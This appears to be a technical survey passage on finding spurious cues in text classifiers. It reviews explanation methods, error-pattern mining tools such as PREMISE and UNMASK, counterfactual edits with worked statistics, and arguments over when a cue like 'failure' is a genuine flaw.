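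To see whether their tests help with debugging, He and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes on a coast and cats in a bedroom, which it classified with 97% accuracy. It was 90% accurate on the backgrounds alone but only 58% on the objects alone, so it had learned to rely mainly on the background. The noisy variant did better than integrated gradients in the three tests on this network, and its explanations also matched the background more closely (a similarity of 0.81 versus 0.25). The researchers concluded that their tests can help developers choose a better method.

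The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one network and a debatable standard. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's prediction matched the new background in about 65% of pictures, so the object still determined the prediction in the rest. In the researchers' example, integrated gradients had marked both the sky and the airplane, which may accurately describe what the network used. The two methods also ranked in the opposite order on film reviews, so a recommendation based on pictures doesn't necessarily apply to text.

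### When nobody suspects the cue

In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone who did not, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their experiments used only images: hand X-rays for estimating a child's stage of development, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They trained a small image network and a larger standard one, ResNet-50.

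The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each was paired with a single label. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images from children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had given a different label. They counted the model as affected if it switched to the signal's label on more than 85% of those images. To count as normal, a model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal and label.

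The tests covered three types of explanation. Attribution methods highlight the parts of an image that matter to the model's output. Concept methods measure how sensitive a label's score is to a concept the user defines with a set of examples, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". Influence methods rank the training images by how much they affected the model's result on a given image.

For the attribution methods, the researchers measured the visual similarity between explanations. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays. It combines gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which had similar scores, and lists Guided Backprop separately.

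| What the researchers compared | Tag: three methods | Tag: Guided Backprop | Blur: three methods | Blur: Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected model's explanation and the signal's true location | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Affected and normal models, image without the signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Affected and normal models, image with the signal | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
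| Normal model's explanation and the signal's location | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

The methods located the tag fairly well in affected models, but not the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal models, which ignored it, so a highlighted tag is only weak evidence that a model relies on it.

The comparison on images without the signal is meant to represent the situation of a developer who has never seen the signal. If the affected and normal models have similar explanations for such images, the developer has no sign of a problem. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods gave no warning, but the scores clearly support this only for Guided Backprop. For the other three methods, the two models' explanations differed considerably. A comparison between two separately trained normal models would be needed to tell whether this difference came from the tag or from ordinary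 variation in training. The conclusion may still be right in practice, because a developer usually has no normal model for comparison and would have to notice something odd in the affected model's explanations alone.

The concept method detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them by name. When they tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for affected and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Another method, which cuts images into segments to propose concepts automatically, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples.

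Influence rankings could mislead in a different way. For a tagged X-ray, an affected model's ranking contained more tagged training images, which would be a useful clue for someone already thinking about tags. But those images also shared the X-ray's label, and a common measure of quality counts matching labels, so the affected models scored better on it than normal ones.

Finally, 200 people examined a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

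| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Affected model, no warning | Affected model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept method tended to reject the affected model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations don't work unless the user already suspects the signal. The ratings are a little more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or concept explanations rated the affected model one point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate without showing them what was wrong.

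### What carries over to text

A hospital tag, like a planted word, has a definite place in the input, so a highlight can point to it. The closest equivalents of a blurred background are properties spread over a whole text, such as its length, dialect or formality. A classifier could rely on any of these, and the explanation would show only scattered words of moderate importance. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a reader could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. They tested only cues made of particular words, so their good results for BERT do not extend to properties of a whole text.

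Nobody in their experiment had to recognise an unknown cue, either. A reader would probably notice an invented word such as "#0", but a learned cue may be an ordinary phrase that looks harmless. False alarms are likely to matter for text too. To check for one, an investigator can train a second model on data without the suspected cue and see whether the explanation still highlights the phrase.

None of these tests covers a large language model that classifies texts from instructions in a prompt. Developers with access to such a model's weights can plant a cue in it by fine-tuning. They have good reason to do so before trusting a method that has worked only on smaller models, given the differences between BERT and the LSTM.

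An explanation with nothing suspicious in it can support a narrow conclusion. If a method has reliably found single planted words in a BERT classifier, and it ranks a suspected word in the text low, that word probably didn't decide the prediction. The word may still decide other predictions, and a different cue may have decided this one.

If a cue is rare, explanations that don't show it are weaker evidence that the classifier ignores it than they appear. Suppose a classifier relies on a phrase that occurs in one review out of 100. Someone who examines 50 random reviews has a 61% chance of not seeing the phrase (0.99^50 = 0.61), and would need to examine 299 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An investigator who suspects a phrase should instead collect texts that contain it and explain the score of the label it seems to favour. Adebayo and colleagues give the same advice for images.

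Starting from a mistake makes rare cues easier to find, because a phrase that caused the mistake must be in the misclassified text. But some spurious cues cause few mistakes in the available data. A classifier that relies only on a rating such as "7 / 10" in a review will usually be right, so an investigator who looks only at errors may miss the cue.

### Readers who supply their own reasons

Even when a method finds the right words, someone has to interpret them. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) studied this with 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half by writers paid to imagine a stay. A simple classifier told them apart with 86% accuracy, and the word "Chicago" was one of its strongest signs of a fake. People who invent a visit tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places.

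The researchers interviewed 16 engineering students, 12 of whom had studied example reviews with the important words highlighted. All 12 were confused about why the classifier had picked those words, and made up their own reasons to help them remember. One student said there was no "rhyme or reason" to the words. The sample is small, but the highlights alone did not lead these students to the real reason, even though they had technical training and the model was simple enough for its word weights to be exact.

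Readers can also misjudge how important a highlighted word is. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences each, with randomly chosen shades of red behind the words. A darker shade represented greater importance to the model, and participants rated the importance of one word in each sentence. The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but people also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings. One participant gave a full stop a middling rating despite its red shading, because they didn't see why a full stop would matter.

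Schuff and colleagues asked people for ratings rather than reasons, and their results show that people mix their own opinion of a word with the information in the highlight. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) overstate this in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* when they cite the experiment as showing that people invented incorrect explanations for the highlighted words. In a follow-up that used real attribution scores, the effect of emotional meaning was absent, but word length still affected the ratings. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed that effect.

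This tendency could mislead someone investigating the Solaris review. "Failure" is a strongly negative word, so a reader will readily accept it as the cause of a negative prediction. If the classifier had reacted to "if" or a comma instead, the reader might dismiss the correct explanation as noise.

Qu and colleagues tested ways to help readers with cues that look wrong but are valid. In Amazon reviews, "problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", and "fit" predicts a negative one because buyers rarely mention the fit unless it is bad. They chose only words whose removal made the classifier significantly less accurate, then asked 300 people which sentiment each word predicted.

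People who saw only the word were right half the time, no better than guessing. A chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word improved their answers but did not help them explain the pattern, and they did not find it helpful or trustworthy. Example phrases helped them better describe how reviewers use the word. People did best when they saw the chart together with examples or phrases.

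An investigator can do the same for "is a failure" by counting the labels of the training texts that contain it and reading a sample of the texts with each label. This can show why the model might have learned the phrase, but the investigator still needs to test how the model behaves on those texts.

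## Testing whether the pattern drives other predictions

Zhang and colleagues describe strongly interacting words as a feature "memorized by the DNN". This is a claim that the DNN relies on the feature, so the evidence for it has to come from other texts.

An investigator can search the classifier's errors for the same pattern, compare error rates on texts with and without it, and edit texts to see whether removing it changes the prediction. Searching and comparing take little work because they need only recorded predictions. But a pattern can be common in errors because it occurs in difficult texts, and only editing can rule this out.

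### Searching the errors

A common phrase will appear in many errors and in even more correct predictions, so a useful search has to compare the two. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, developed a program called PREMISE that does this. In their toy example, a model that answers questions about pictures fails on "How many ducks are in the picture?" and "How many roosters are in the puddle?" but succeeds on "Do you see ducks in the puddle?" The word "ducks" occurs in both groups, while "how" and "many" occur together only in the failures.

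With thousands of words to combine, a search will find many such differences by chance, and many will overlap. PREMISE limits them with the minimum description length principle, which favours the set of patterns M that gives the shortest complete description of the data D:

L(M) + L(D | M)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the patterns. The second is the number needed to record which words occur in which texts, given the patterns and which predictions were wrong.

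Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 20 texts wrong, and a phrase occurs in six of the 20. There are 38,760 ways to choose six texts from 20, so recording where the phrase occurs takes log₂ 38,760 = 15.2 bits. If all six texts are among the 10 errors, there are only 210 ways to choose them, which takes 7.7 bits and saves 7.5. If three are errors and three are not, the saving is only 1.4 bits. PREMISE adds a pattern only if doing so saves more bits than it takes to write the pattern down.

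PREMISE starts with single words and repeatedly adds or merges patterns, each time choosing the change that shortens the description most. Each new pattern must also pass Fisher's exact test, which checks whether its frequency differs between right and wrong predictions by more than chance would explain. It can treat related words as alternatives, so "what" with "color", "colors" or "colour" counts as one pattern.

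Hedderich and colleagues applied PREMISE to a network that marks the names of people, places and organisations. The network labels words instead of whole texts, but the search works the same way. The network had an F1 score of 0.93 on CoNLL03, the dataset it learned from, but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, which covers more topics. PREMISE found 190 patterns in 16,000 OntoNotes sentences. One, made up of the bracket codes "-LRB-" and "-RRB-", pointed to a difference in formatting. "Wall Street" pointed to different conventions for marking names. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" led to excerpts from the Bible in which nobody had marked the names, so those errors were in the labels.

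To test whether the patterns were useful, Hedderich and colleagues trained the network further on five sentences for each of the top 50 patterns. The F1 score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 when they chose sentences at random. The search had evidently found inputs on which the network needed more training, but the result doesn't show that the words in the patterns caused the errors. For example, "how many" appears in questions that require counting, and a model that cannot count will fail on them however they are worded.

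PREMISE is also a poor way to check a rare phrase. Writing down three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 40 bits, and a phrase that occurs in two errors out of 138 would save far less than that. If "is a failure" is already suspected, counting its occurrences directly is better. For wider searches, *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) provides a Python library, PyPremise.

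### Checking an interaction in other sentences

The words in a recurring group may interact differently each time they appear together. *Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tests for this with a method called Mahé. For each sentence, Mahé runs the classifier on thousands of altered copies, fits a model that adds up single-word effects, and trains small neural networks to fit what that model misses. The output of these networks gives the interaction scores.

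The test has two parts:

1. Find other sentences in which the same two words interact, and check whether the interaction always has the same sign. The words need not be adjacent, so "not" and "bad" match in both "this is not bad" and "this does not seem that bad".
2. Choose one sentence, train the classifier to reverse the pair's interaction there, and check whether it also reverses in the others. If it does, the classifier probably handles the pair through something that the sentences share.

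Tsang and colleagues applied the test to an LSTM that classifies film reviews. The signs of the interactions they examined were almost always consistent, and reversing an interaction in one sentence reversed it in nearly all the others. Accuracy fell by 1.5% on average.

Two of the consistently positive pairs were "too" with "bad" and "only" with "worse". Tsang and colleagues took this to mean that the LSTM treats these pairs as positive sentiment, and called it misbehaviour. The scores don't establish that, because two words can have a positive interaction while their total effect is negative, as with "boring" and "disappointing". They would need to show that "too bad" raises the positive score overall.

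The retraining can also have side effects. In a translation model, "this" with "event" favoured the French word "cet" in all 38 sentences tested before the change and opposed it in all 39 tested afterwards. But when the researchers reversed the interaction between "this" and "incident", the model translated "This incident made it into the music video" as "C'est pas mal du tout ca!" ("That's not bad at all!"). The standard score for translation quality fell by only 3.4%. An investigator should run this test on a copy of the classifier and check that the interactions between unrelated word pairs keep their signs.

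A consistent sign is good evidence that the model handles a pair in a regular way, but it doesn't measure the interaction's size. An interaction can have the same sign everywhere and still be too weak to change any prediction.

### Comparing error rates

The most informative existing texts are those in which the cue favours a label other than the correct one. In a negative review, the other words also point to a negative label, so a negative prediction is little evidence that the classifier relies on "is a failure". A classifier that does rely on the phrase should make more mistakes on positive reviews that contain it.

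Suppose a classifier has judged 1,400 positive reviews, 400 of which contain the phrase. It predicts negative for 90 of those 400, or 22.5%, and for 60 of the other 1,000, or 6%. A two-proportion z-test compares this difference with the variation that chance would produce. The overall error rate is 150 / 1,400 = 0.107, so:

z = (0.225 − 0.06) / √(0.107 × 0.893 × (1/400 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 9.0

A value above 2.33 would be significant at the 1% level, so chance is not a credible explanation for a z of 9.0.

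The phrase may still have no effect on the classifier. A favourable review that contains "is a failure" usually has to outweigh it with praise, so it is likely to mix praise and criticism, and mixed reviews are harder to classify. The same 1,400 reviews could divide up like this:

| Positive reviews | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 84 errors in 280 (30%) | 12 errors in 40 (30%) |
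| Not mixed | 6 errors in 120 (5%) | 48 errors in 960 (5%) |
| All | 90 errors in 400 (22.5%) | 60 errors in 1,000 (6%) |

Here the phrase makes no difference to the error rate within either kind of review. The overall error rates differ only because 70% of the reviews with the phrase are mixed, compared with 4% of the others.

Comparing similar reviews removes this problem, but the two groups may also differ in length, irony or the films they discuss. An investigator cannot match them on every property, and may not think of the one that affects the classifier's predictions.

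### Editing the text

A counterfactual edit avoids the matching problem by comparing a text with a slightly different version of itself. The investigator adds or removes the cue without changing the text's correct label, then records how the classifier's output changes. The table shows some edits of the Solaris review, which should still be classified as positive.

| Edited sentence | What the edit does |
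|---|---|
| if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' falls short it is a glorious failure | Removes "is a failure" |
| if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious one | Removes the second "failure" only |
| if soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure | Leaves the cue alone, as a control |
| if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a flop it is a glorious flop | Replaces the cue with a synonym |
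| steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a glorious success | Removes the cue and all the criticism |
| if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a failure | Removes the praise, so the label changes |
| if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' it is a glorious failure | Removes the cue but breaks the grammar |

The first three edits are useful. If removing "is a failure" lowers the probability of the negative label much more than removing the director's first name does, the phrase probably contributed to the mistake.

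The last four can each spoil the test. If "flop" has the same effect as "failure", the classifier may be responding to the phrase's meaning, and the edit will make the phrase seem irrelevant. "A glorious success" is so much more favourable that almost any classifier should change its output. In the version without "glorious", the negative label is right. A classifier may also react to broken grammar itself.

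*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows how unnatural text can mislead. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a positive probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma look fairly important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977, while "not" gave 0.457 because it changed the meaning. An edited sentence can read naturally and still no longer fit its original label, so someone has to check both the wording and the label.

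No edit of the Solaris review is ideal, because the sentence concedes a weakness before praising the film. Removing "is a failure" means either expressing the weakness in other words or making the review more favourable. The "falls short" version keeps the criticism, so it tests the effect of the wording more than the effect of the criticism being there.

Adding the phrase to other positive reviews allows a better control. For example, an investigator could rewrite the SST-2 review "a warm, funny, engaging film" as "if it is a failure, it is a warm, funny, engaging failure" and as "if it is a western, it is a warm, funny, engaging western". The two sentences have the same structure, so a difference in output should come mainly from "failure". Repeating this with many reviews would directly test whether the classifier follows the phrase even when the context outweighs it, as suspected in the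 Solaris error.

The statistics use the change within each pair:

Δp = p(edited text) − p(original text)

Here p is the probability of the label that the cue favours. Suppose removing the phrase from five reviews changes the negative probability by −0.40, −0.10, −0.25, 0 and −0.15. The average is −0.18 and the standard deviation s is 0.15. A paired t-test divides the average by its standard error, s/√n, which gives t = −2.6. With five pairs, this narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Twenty pairs with the same average and spread would give t = −5.3, which is strong evidence that removing the phrase lowers the negative probability.

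Changes in probability are hard to interpret when the classifier is nearly certain. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.990, the change is less than one percentage point, but the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1. Kim and colleagues measure changes in log-odds, which would show this as a large effect. It makes sense to report changes in both probability and log-odds.

### UNMASK: automating the tests

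Writing and checking hundreds of edits by hand is slow, and investigators can test only the cues they think of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models for both tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the system mainly on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

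UNMASK works as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that are not needed for the task. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains 'never', 'no' or 'not'".
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o corrects faulty ones. The program also removes near-duplicates.
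3. Fisher's exact test checks whether each rule is associated with a label, with a correction for the number of tests. The association must hold again on texts that the program set aside.
4. The comparison of error rates described above screens the ten highest-scoring rules.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen judges the label without being told what it should be. GPT-4o tries again if an edit fails.
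6. A rule counts as confirmed if the edits lower the probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level.

When a pattern is written as a rule, the same definition can be used to find texts, check edits and later retrain the classifier. On MNLI, UNMASK reduced 625 proposals to 172 distinct working rules and then to ten. The edits confirmed nine of the ten on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the same rules were confirmed in three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the rules. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the rule is true with the odds when it is false.

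| Pattern | Favoured label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change, in points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
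| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The changes appear to be BERT's, because the paper puts RoBERTa's below 3 points for the rules that it confirmed only on BERT.

The edits are worth the effort. All ten rules passed the comparison of error rates on both models, but the edits then eliminated one rule for BERT and four for RoBERTa.

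Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last rule in the table that a model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. This is reasonable in general, but the rule is weak evidence for it. Its average change of −7.4 points was larger than that of a rule they did confirm, and it probably went unconfirmed because only 27 pairs were available. They calculate that a test of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect they observed, so the failure to confirm the rule does not show that the model doesn't use the association.

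A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that the system had accepted and judged that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Five of the sample's 50 MNLI edits failed the label check, though all five were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If each of the five had lowered the probability by 80 points, they alone would have produced an average change of −8 points, as large as some of the confirmed effects. However, the same edits had little effect on RoBERTa for three of the rules that UNMASK confirmed on BERT. Changes in meaning should have affected RoBERTa too, so they are unlikely to explain BERT's results for those rules.

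Attributing an effect to one rule is harder because, when several patterns occur in a text, GPT-4o's edit is meant to remove them all. Each measured change is therefore an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. One example edit, to a hypothesis about pagodas in Nepal, removed four patterns at once. It changed "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may" to "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot" and "no one knows" to "is unknown". The negation rule now returns false only because its list of 21 words leaves out "cannot". The sentence still contains a negation, so a classifier that responds to negation in general might not change its prediction.

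UNMASK also found ten rules for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of them contain words for religious, racial or sexual identities. All ten passed on both models when edits could remove several patterns together, but the rule for interjections failed on BERT when an edit had to leave the other patterns in place.

### Using the rules for repair

If a classifier's reliance on a pattern is a flaw, reducing that reliance should improve accuracy on texts where the pattern misleads. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words are a poor guide to whether one sentence implies the other. BERT scored 52.4% on it, close to guessing. Ravuru and Srivastava then trained BERT alongside a simple model whose only input is the rules' outputs, so that BERT gains little from learning what the rules already predict. They also gave more weight to rare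 combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy rose by 12.58 points to 65.0% on HANS and fell by at most 1.2 points on MNLI. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

BERT still failed most of the hardest cases, in which the hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise but does not follow from it. Its accuracy on these rose from 1.4% to only 19.3%. Much of the overall gain did not require language-model proposals. With a closely related training method, BERT reached 63.8% on HANS using UNMASK's rules and 60.5%, in one training run, using single words chosen by a simple statistic.

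Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups of comments (toxic or not, for each of eight identities). Retraining only the final layer on texts balanced with UNMASK's rules raised it from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study reached 70.1% with the same kind of retraining, using identity labels supplied by people. UNMASK matched that result without those labels, though BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

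### The null result on film reviews

On sentiment, the edits did not confirm that any of the rules drove BERT's predictions. UNMASK found ten rules each for SST-2 and IMDb, most of them lists of words such as "worst", "cheap" and "lazy". Only five SST-2 rules and eight IMDb rules had enough texts to test. Removing the words changed BERT's probability for the associated label by an average of −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDb. The researchers used one training run and did not test RoBERTa.

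Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are part of what the task measures, and they describe the associations as ones that models have "learned to ignore". But it would be surprising if a sentiment classifier ignored "terrible". The result probably arose because the edits had to keep the label. If a negative review has to stay negative without the word "terrible", the rest of the text must express the same opinion, and a competent classifier will still predict negative. The result shows that BERT did not need those particular words, but they may still have influenced its predictions when they were present.

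The CivilComments results also conflict with the argument from the nature of the task. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. Yet removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's toxic probability by 66.8 points, the largest effect in that experiment. The difference may come from how much other evidence the edited texts contained, or from how confident BERT was.

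The null result is very weak evidence about fragments found by interaction analysis. UNMASK did not test "is a failure" or "humorless horror movie". On MNLI, it edited only texts whose correct label was the one the pattern favours. If it did the same for film reviews, it tested negative words only in negative reviews, which would have excluded the Solaris review.

An investigator could adapt the procedure by writing the suspected fragment as a rule and editing only texts whose correct label contradicts the rule. This works only for patterns that can be defined as a calculation on the text, such as length or a combination of words, not for topic or style.

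### Edits that reveal cues behind correct predictions

The search for a cue can also start from texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, applied metamorphic testing to such texts. This method from software engineering checks whether a program's output changes when it should stay the same. They used film reviews from SST-2, news articles and software issue reports, and four fine-tuned models with 66 million to about 500 million parameters.

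An explanation method ranks the words in a text by importance. A language model then rewrites the text to weaken or remove the top word, or inserts a distracting word taken from a misclassified text. One filter checks that the original and edited texts imply each other, and another rejects edits that make the text much less fluent. An edit that passes both filters and changes the prediction counts as a verified failure.

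Deleting the most important word from SST-2 reviews changed DistilBERT's prediction in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% of the edits both changed the prediction and passed the filters. Most of the apparent failures came from edits that altered the meaning or produced unnatural text. Anyone who counts changed predictions without filtering the edits will therefore greatly overestimate how fragile a classifier is.

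Chen and Besenk report that explanation-guided testing produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods. Most of this gain came from having a language model rewrite the text. The explanations themselves added much less:

| Type of edit | Important word chosen by explanation | Random word |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken or remove a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Insert a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% |

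Each figure is the share of edits that led to verified failures. Only the first difference is statistically significant. An investigator with no particular suspicion could do almost as well by rewriting random words and keeping the edits that change the prediction.

People who checked a sample of the edits accepted by the meaning filter agreed that 94.7% kept the correct label. The filter is still sometimes too lenient. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and this edit passes both filters. A classifier that switches to negative here is arguably correct, so it is worth reading the verified failures before drawing conclusions from them.

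Some failures point to specific cues. Removing "(AFP)", the abbreviation of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Chen and Besenk take this as a sign that the model had learned which agencies cover which topics, though one headline shows only that the cue affected that prediction. Their evidence for the word "bug" is broader, because removing it from software reports consistently led BART-large, the largest encoder-decoder model in the study, to misclassify them even when the rest of the report clearly described an error. This supports the claim that the model relies on the word, but a developer might reasonably want it to treat "bug" as evidence of a bug.

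## Deciding whether a recurring pattern is a flaw

Tests on other texts can show that a classifier relies on "failure" as a sign of a bad review, but not whether it should. Neither a collection of errors nor high accuracy is enough to decide that, because even a sound cue causes some errors, and a classifier can get thousands of answers right using an unsound one.

### A cue that helps and harms

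Suppose "failure" occurs in 1,000 correctly labelled reviews, 920 of them negative. A classifier that predicts "negative" whenever the word appears makes 80 errors, all on positive reviews. A second classifier judges only by the rest of the review and makes 150 errors, 120 on negative reviews and 30 on positive ones. Following the word reduces total errors, because it prevents 120 on negative reviews and adds only 50 on positive ones.

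The first classifier's 80 errors alone would make its reliance on "failure" look like a flaw, because ignoring the word corrects 50 of them. But ignoring it would also cause errors on 120 reviews that the classifier now gets right, which are not among the 80.

Now suppose 60 of the reviews contain a phrase such as "glorious failure" or "noble failure", and 55 of these are positive. A third classifier treats each such phrase as a unit that signals praise, and relies on the word "failure" everywhere else.

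| Classifier | Errors on 920 negative reviews | Errors on 80 positive reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows "failure" | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Ignores "failure" | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Follows "failure" except in phrases like "glorious failure" | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The first classifier looked good compared with the second, but it makes 50 more errors than the third. Its use of "failure" as a bad sign is still correct. The flaw is that it has no exception to that rule, and deleting the cue would make the classifier worse.

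The comparison is fair only if the third classifier is a realistic alternative. Sixty examples may be enough to teach a pretrained model the exception, but two probably would not be. The comparison should also count only errors on reviews not used in training, because a classifier could memorise an exception for each of the 80 positive reviews without improving on new ones.

Counting errors has a more serious limit, which is that relying on a spurious pattern can reduce them. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the SST-2 texts containing "Spielberg" are positive. This association is as strong as the invented one for "failure", so a classifier could reduce its errors just as much by relying on the director's name. But the name is not a reason to call a review favourable,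 and the classifier would misjudge reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

Counting errors this way can also hide the harm done by moderation services that rely on group names. If 920 of 1,000 comments naming an ethnic group were toxic, a service that removed all 1,000 could make fewer errors than one that ignored the name, but that would not justify silencing everyone who wrote one of the 80 harmless comments.

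### Competency problems

Under the strictest standard, "Spielberg" and "failure" are equally spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every word x:

p(label | x) = 0.5

They call tasks that meet this condition "competency problems". Their example is the word "amazing", which can appear in negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentences. A competent reader knows this and judges a review by how its words combine.

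To find words that break the condition, they use a z-statistic, where p̂ is the share of texts containing the word that have a given label and n is the number of those texts:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

For "failure", z is (0.92 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 1,000) = 26.6. The threshold is about 5 with the strict correction applied to a vocabulary of 28,000 words. A word that occurs in 1,000 reviews would exceed that threshold even if only 58% of them had the same label, so most of the common words of praise or criticism would probably count as artifacts.

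Gardner and colleagues trace such artifacts to the way people collect data. In their model, people discard a text with probability r when a word in it appears with an unexpected label, which raises the share of the expected label to 1 / (2 − r). For that share to reach 92%, people would have to discard 91% of the favourable reviews containing "failure". The researchers offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome. It suits datasets of sentences people wrote for the purpose, but film critics usually write "failure" because they dislike the film.

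Gardner and colleagues accept that such correlations help classify reviews accurately, but object to them when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. By their standard, the pattern the first classifier learned could be acceptable in a service that summarises reviews but a flaw in a model meant to demonstrate understanding.

The choice of goal can reverse the ranking of the first two classifiers. On the original 1,000 reviews, the one that follows "failure" is 92% accurate and the one that ignores it is 85% accurate. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews containing the word, their accuracies are 50% and 75%. The third classifier is the most accurate on both, at 97% and 84%. A balanced test is therefore a good way to expose a missing exception. Balancing the training data is riskier because, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*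 (2022) warns, too much balancing discards meaningful signal.

Whether the "glorious failure" pattern is an artifact depends on what counts as a single feature. Gardner and colleagues mostly count words, and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If only words count, reading the phrase as a unit combines features in the way they want models to learn. But a phrase can work much like a single word. If phrases count too, the 60 reviews with "glorious failure" and related phrases give a z of 6.5, and the exception that improved the classifier is another artifact.

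### Whether the label depends on the word

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the competency standard treats two kinds of correlation alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Both words are informative, but the label is invariant only to replacing "pizza".

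A label can also depend on a word that predicts nothing by itself. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four sentences. "It was great" and "it wasn't awful" are positive, and "it was awful" and "it wasn't great" are negative. Half of the sentences with "great" are positive, so the word passes the competency test, but swapping it for "awful" always reverses the label.

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that help predict the label even though replacing them wouldn't change the correct label. "Spielberg" is such a word, but "failure" isn't, because replacing it with "success" would turn many negative reviews into positive ones. By this standard, the first classifier isn't using an irrelevant word when it relies on "failure", but the standard doesn't address whether the classifier combines "failure" correctly with "glorious".

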